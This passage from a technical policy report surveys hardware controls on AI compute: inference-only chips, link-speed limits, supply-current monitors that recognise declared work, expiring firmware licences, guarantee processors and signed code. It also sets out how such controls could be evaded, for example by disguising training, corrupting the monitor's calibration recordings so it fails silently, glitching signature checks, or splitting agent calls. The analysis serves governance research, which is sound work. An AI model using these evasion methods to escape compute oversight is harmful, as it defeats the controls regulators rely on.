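Ning and Wentzlaff propose adding architectural limits to the existing measures of theoretical speed, because two chips with the same peak rate can perform very differently on a language model. Using both kinds of measure narrowed the spread of performance by a factor of up to 42.4. Ning and Wentzlaff also show how rules could define gaming chips by a design that inherently limits AI performance, instead of by whether the maker markets them for data centres. Like other fixed limits, such a specification would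 be easy to inspect, but nobody could lift it in an emergency or for a trusted user, and it would not affect chips already sold.

### Chips that run models but train them poorly

Some policies would restrict training but not inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, lists inference-only chips among the technologies whose development would have to start early, because most of the methods it describes need years of research.

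The backward pass, like inference, consists largely of matrix multiplications, so a programmable chip that is good at one can usually do the other. Specialisation alone does not prevent this. Semiconductor Engineering's *Heterogeneous System with Specialized HW for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2025) describes SPAD, a simulated system that Ning and Wentzlaff helped to design, with separate chips for prefill and decode. Its prefill chips were 8% faster at prefill than simulated H100s and had a 52% lower hardware cost, but an operator could still assign either type of chip to the other phase.

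Memory would be a better thing to limit. A common way of training uses about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records, compared with 2 bytes for inference at 16-bit precision. A 70-billion-weight model would need about 1,120 gigabytes to train and 140 to run. If each chip had little memory, a developer would have to spread training over many more chips, which would then have to exchange a lot of data.

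*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) goes much further and builds the model's weights permanently into the circuits. The aim is to save the energy that chips in consumer devices waste by fetching the same weights for every token. Such a chip could not train its model, and its owner would have to buy another chip to correct a fault in the weights or switch to a better model. It would also be useless for graphics or science.

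Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which can carry the text that users send and receive but not the updates that training requires. Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte per second. At four bytes per token, this is enough for 250,000 tokens per second. Sending one full set of 16-bit updates for a 70-billion-weight model would take

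140,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours.

The 128 chips could still train a model by themselves, but not a very large one. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would take about 600 years to perform the 10^27 operations that Aguirre proposes as a limit on training.

Scher and Thiergart see advances in distributed training as a major obstacle. Developers are learning to train on separate groups of chips that combine their results only occasionally. Suppose the groups exchanged updates every 500 steps, each step took ten seconds, and the updates were compressed to a thirtieth of their size. The steps would take about 83 minutes and sending the updates about 78. Training might then run at around half speed, or faster if the groups kept computing during the exchange. The limit would have to be tighter, leaving less room for inference traffic, especially images and video. Inspectors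 would also need physical access to confirm that nobody had added another cable.

Limiting the speed of links between groups of chips would also slow some non-AI work. A climate simulation spread over thousands of chips has to exchange data between neighbouring sections of its grid after every step. Film rendering would need little traffic between groups because frames can be rendered separately.

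## Could a chip run at full speed only for declared or licensed work?

Under a permission system, somebody lists the work that may run at full speed, and the system slows or flags everything else. A detector that looks for forbidden work, by contrast, has to recognize it in every disguise an operator might invent.

Hidden training can get past a detector by not looking like training. Under a permission system, it has to look like a permitted program, which is harder. But a permission system will sometimes mistakenly slow legitimate programs that are new or unusual.

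| | Detector for forbidden work | Permission system |
|---|---|---|
| Known forbidden program | Slowed | Slowed |
| Known permitted program | Full speed | Full speed |
| New or unusual program | Full speed, unless it resembles forbidden work | Slowed, unless it resembles permitted work |

This may cause little disruption for a company that serves the same few models all year. On a university cluster, where researchers write new programs every week, the system would constantly slow legitimate work unless somebody kept the list up to date.

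### Recognising declared work from its current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on an Nvidia H200. It measured current with a coil around the GPU's auxiliary power cable, as Gargiulo and Kulp had done, and recorded 23.4 hours in 62 runs. The declared work was an idle GPU and inference (prefill and decode) with a small language model of 168 million weights. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference as a separate program, varying the timing of the training steps, adding padding, or lowering the GPU's power limit.

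The monitor divides the current into five-second windows and calculates 25 numbers that describe the shape of the signal but not its size. An isolation forest, which is a set of decision trees that split the data at random, then scores each window. A window unlike the others is separated from them after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest only to idle and declared inference, then set the flagging threshold so that 5% of a second set of declared recordings would exceed it.

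The monitor flagged every window in which training ran beside inference, and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises. Kimpson measured these rates on recordings from the development stage, so a separate test day gives better evidence. On that day, the study hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. An alarm required three flagged windows out of five in a row. The monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (In 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began, so the delay describes the other 141.)

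The detectors trained on forbidden work were less dependable on this hardware. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data. The one trained on examples of disguised training caught all three side-by-side runs, but also flagged every window of declared prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the hidden runs. A classifier trained on data from the same GPU did nearly as well as the isolation forest.

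These results come from one GPU running one very small model, and none of the disguises adapted to the monitor. The least suspicious side-by-side window scored 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629, so an operator who could see the scores might need to lower them only slightly to avoid detection. Kimpson did not test the diluted form of light fine-tuning that had been hardest for earlier detectors to catch.

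The study also shows how a permission system treats unfamiliar work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the declared recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Those alarms were correct under the scheme's rules because the programs were undeclared, but a throttle triggered by them would have slowed a physicist's matrix multiplications just as it would slow secret training.

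### One false alarm in 8.8 hours

The monitor raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms per hour.

The alarms would arrive fairly steadily if they were independent, but in bursts if a software update changed the current on every GPU at once. No inspectorate could investigate 11,000 alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require each GPU to run for about 11 years between false alarms.

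The figure is also very uncertain. The alarm occurred during idle time, which made up 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor ran on declared decode for only about 28 minutes and raised no alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour. A busy fleet of 100,000 GPUs could therefore produce anything from no alarms to 630,000 an hour.

If each alarm slowed one GPU for a minute instead of calling an inspector, 11,000 alarms an hour would affect about 0.2% of the fleet's time. Large jobs would be slowed far more often. A permitted job on 1,000 GPUs would trigger about 114 alarms an hour, so at least one of its GPUs would be slow about 85% of the time. If the GPUs wait for each other at every step, one slow GPU would hold up the whole job.

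Kimpson did not connect the monitor to a throttle. Throttling changes the signal, so one false alarm could keep declared work throttled indefinitely unless the recordings also covered that work at the slower speed.

### When the recording itself is corrupt

The monitor depends on recordings of declared work, which somebody has to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that bad recordings cause two kinds of failure. One occurs when a declared workload is missing from the recordings. Any inspector would notice this failure, because the monitor raises alarms while that workload runs. With only decode recorded, it was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time.

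If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can fail silently. Recall that the threshold lets through all but the most unusual 5% of the second set of recordings. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to 340 windows of honest recordings. Training now made up

18 / (340 + 18) ≈ 5%

of the set, so the threshold rose to the level of training. The monitor then missed every window of the best-hidden run. It also raised fewer false alarms on declared work than before, so it seemed to be working better.

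The forest learns what declared work looks like from the other set of recordings, which was almost as easy to corrupt. Once training workloads made up 7% of that set, the monitor no longer flagged any ordinary full fine-tuning.

Honest inspectors can also make the monitor fail silently by mistake. In one test, the forest had learned only from decode, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. Idle time differed so much from decode that it pushed the threshold above the scores for training, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

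Inspectors can check a monitor by running a known training job and seeing whether it raises an alarm. This would have exposed the idle mistake, since that monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, but not the 90 seconds of secret training, where the monitor missed only well-hidden training and still caught more than 99% of the undisguised kind. The test job therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as a real disguise would, so inspectors still have to do some of the guessing about disguises that the method was meant to avoid. They would also need to witness the recordings and spread them over several days, because a monitor based on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of honest decode from other days.

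### Licences that run out

Permission can also be a digital document that the chip checks without having to recognise the work. Petrie's 2024 firmware design, cited in the discussion of caps as an example of a cycle counter, is a form of offline licensing.

1. A regulator writes a licence, a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and grants an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with a private key.
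2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, by any route. The chip does not need an internet connection.
3. The firmware checks the signature against the regulator's public key, confirms that the licence is for this chip, and confirms that its number is higher than that of any licence already used.
4. The firmware records the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
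5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts until it has another valid licence.

This design only switches chips on or off. It does not detect what they are used for, so a licensed chip can train a dangerous model as easily as it can forecast the weather. A regulator could ask owners to state their purpose when they apply for a license, but nothing on the chip would check the answer.

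The need to record used licences limits how often a chip's licence can be renewed. Petrie suggests storing the record in fuses that nobody can reset, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 50 fuses and a five-year life would need licences that last at least 36 days. A regulator could then stop a chip only after its current licence ran out, and an owner could delay that further by saving up licences. To prevent hoarding, Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more licences only after an owner proves it has used its old ones.

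A licensing scheme could also slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. O'Gara and colleagues say such a chip could continue at reduced capacity, and Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which performance falls to 1%. The effect would depend on which aspect of performance was reduced. If only arithmetic fell to 1%, an H100 would still perform about 9.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Decoding at full speed for one user with an 8-billion-weight model needs about 3.4 trillion useful operations per second, or perhaps 27 trillion including the matrix units' padding. A chatbot on an unlicensed chip might therefore keep a third of its speed or more.

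Companies already sell chips with licensed features. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain processor functions. But those customers have much less reason to attack the chip than a government that has been refused a licence to run its AI.

Firmware gives such an attacker a single target. For example, a well-timed voltage disturbance can make a chip skip the step that checks a signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls an essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that routes data, and stops it when the block's own allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy roughly 0.5%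 of an H100.

The regulator would have to sign many more licences, because every block generates a fresh random number and needs a licence that matches it. With a million chips, 1,000 blocks on each and two licences per block per day, this comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can do this, but the signing keys would be in constant use, and anyone who stole them could license every chip those keys cover. Petrie suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

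### A second processor that checks the work

A licence could be more specific about the work if something trustworthy inspected that work. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to provide this inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor, which would ideally sit between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could issue signed statements about what the chip had done and enforce rules, for instance by blocking data transfers.

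Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider four ways to check a workload. The simplest is to keep logs and occasional snapshots of memory for a human auditor. Another is to scan programs automatically, but this is workload detection again, with the same false positives and the same risk that developers disguise their workloads. A third is to let developers use the chip only through approved software that offers no forbidden functions.

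The most ambitious is for the developer to declare each operation, such as "multiply these two matrices and store the result here", while the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of the power of a Blackwell chip, Nvidia's generation after the H100. Suppose it checks one operation in 192. A developer who lied about 1,000 operations would escape detection with a probability of

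(191/192)^1000 ≈ 0.5%.

The processor checks only what the chip did, so undecidability is not an obstacle. The check produces a verified list of operations, which other software could use to work out whether the chip was training a model.

The list could be very long. Petrie and Aarne estimate ten kernels per second for each chip and a kilobyte to describe each kernel, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of records every second. Ten kernels per second seems far too low for inference. A model that launches 300 kernels per token and produces 50 tokens per second launches 15,000 kernels per second. Software could compress the records because much of their content is repeated, but the scheme would need a good compression method.

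Limits on total computation need less detail. The difficulty is avoiding counting the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A kept a single running total, it would add B's reported total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's solution, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed and sends the list with the data. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

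A developer might try to escape this count by exporting a half-trained model and re-importing it as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore delay outside data for months unless an auditor vouched for it.

### Signed code

A chip could also refuse to run any program that lacks an approved signature. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for chips that handle the most sensitive AI models. The draft is meant to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing a company's models and does not cover throttling. All code in the protected area would have to pass tests and be signed before it could run. Experiments designed by AI systems would run elsewhere.

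Approved programs can still do forbidden things in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could string together permitted operations to smuggle data out. Similarly, if a regulator tried to restrict training by signing individual kernels, a developer could assemble a training run from matrix multiplications approved for inference. Their draft mentions two possible remedies. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's firmware verifies the order of tasks as well as the tasks themselves. Alternatively, programmers could merge many steps into larger kernels and have reviewers check that these are safe in any combination, but this would make software harder to write.

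Thiergart and colleagues also note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the CPU to verify code, so the accelerator does not control the check. They hope to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

Most of the other hardware for permission systems also still exists only as designs. In April 2026, Ansari classed flexHEGs and off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes.

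| Part of a permission system | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signature checks on firmware | In use on current AI chips |
| Paid licences for processor features | On sale |
| Recognising declared work from its current | Tested on one GPU |
| Firmware licences for AI chips | Designed |
| Security blocks across the chip | Designed |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Designed, with a prototype that measures power |
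| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Concept only |

Petrie and Aarne thought in 2025 that a $10 million to $100 million project could produce a working flexHEG, which could be deployed in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing data centres. They wanted flexHEGs in large data centres by 2027, which now looks unlikely.

### Who signs, and how quickly

Whoever issues licences can shut down the chips by doing nothing. To avoid giving one government that power, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring k out of n parties to approve a change to the rules, and the same method could apply to licences. Any k parties could then grant a licence, and any n − k + 1 could block it. If three of five governments must sign, any three can also block. If all five must sign, a bad approval is less likely, but any one of them can shut down the chips.

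One compromise is to guarantee a minimum speed. Petrie and Aarne describe a fallback set of rules that partly throttles the chip but that no later update can revoke. A country might accept this more readily than a complete off-switch. The minimum would be hard to set, because raising it would offer more protection but weaken the policy. A security flaw in the fallback would also be permanent unless owners agreed to fix it.

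Rival governments would have to trust the hardware as well as the signers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a bloc that built the guarantee processors for another could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, with the device locking unless the two processors agreed. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%, and it would give either bloc a way to stop the chip.

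Nvidia's mining limiter failed because card owners could keep using an old driver indefinitely. Licences that expire would solve this problem. A licence can require a minimum software version, so a chip without the latest rules stops when its licence runs out. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months.

For ordinary users, the speed of approval may matter more than who gives it. Suppose a new program needs one day at full speed and runs at 25% for the t days until somebody approves it. If t is less than four, it finishes after

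1 + 0.75t days.

With a one-day wait for approval, the job takes 1.75 days, and with a three-day wait it takes 3.25. If the chip refused to run unapproved programs, the job would take 2 and 4 days. A throttle therefore delays work less than a halt does, but the delay is still serious for a researcher who changes a program ten times a day. Much AI software also generates new kernels as it runs, to suit the data, so a signer would have to approve the tool that generates them or forbid the practice. Quick automatic approval would reduce the delay, but a careless approver could let in programs the system is meant to stop.

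The schemes differ in how much they reveal. Offline licensing needs only a list of chips and owners. A guarantee processor would have access to almost everything, but could keep it inside the enclosure and release only a signed statement that the work followed the rules. False alarms make privacy harder to protect, because a developer whose secret new method triggers one may have to choose between revealing the method and accepting the slowdown. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, harmless program that triggers the same alarm.

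### Could a permitted program still serve an agent?

Under most of these schemes, an agent could run at full speed on a chip with permission for inference. The agent's loop runs in ordinary software outside the accelerator, so an inference server can answer its calls without any change to the server's code. The code's signature remains valid and the licence still covers the chip. A power monitor should classify the work as declared inference, provided the recordings included prompts as long as the agent's. If they did not, the monitor might flag the agent, but also any chat with a long prompt.

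Signed serving software could help with this because it can track which calls belong to the same conversation. The signer could approve only programs that limit the length of a conversation or enforce a pause between calls. With a minimum pause of 30 seconds, a request that needed nine calls would take at least four minutes, while a single question would not be delayed. An operator could try to evade the rule by presenting each call as a new conversation. If the program did not share its cache between conversations, the chip would then have to reprocess the whole context on every call, which is about 120,000 tokens for the coding agents described earlier. That would itself be a substantial throttle, though it would also slow chatbots that make several calls to answer one question.
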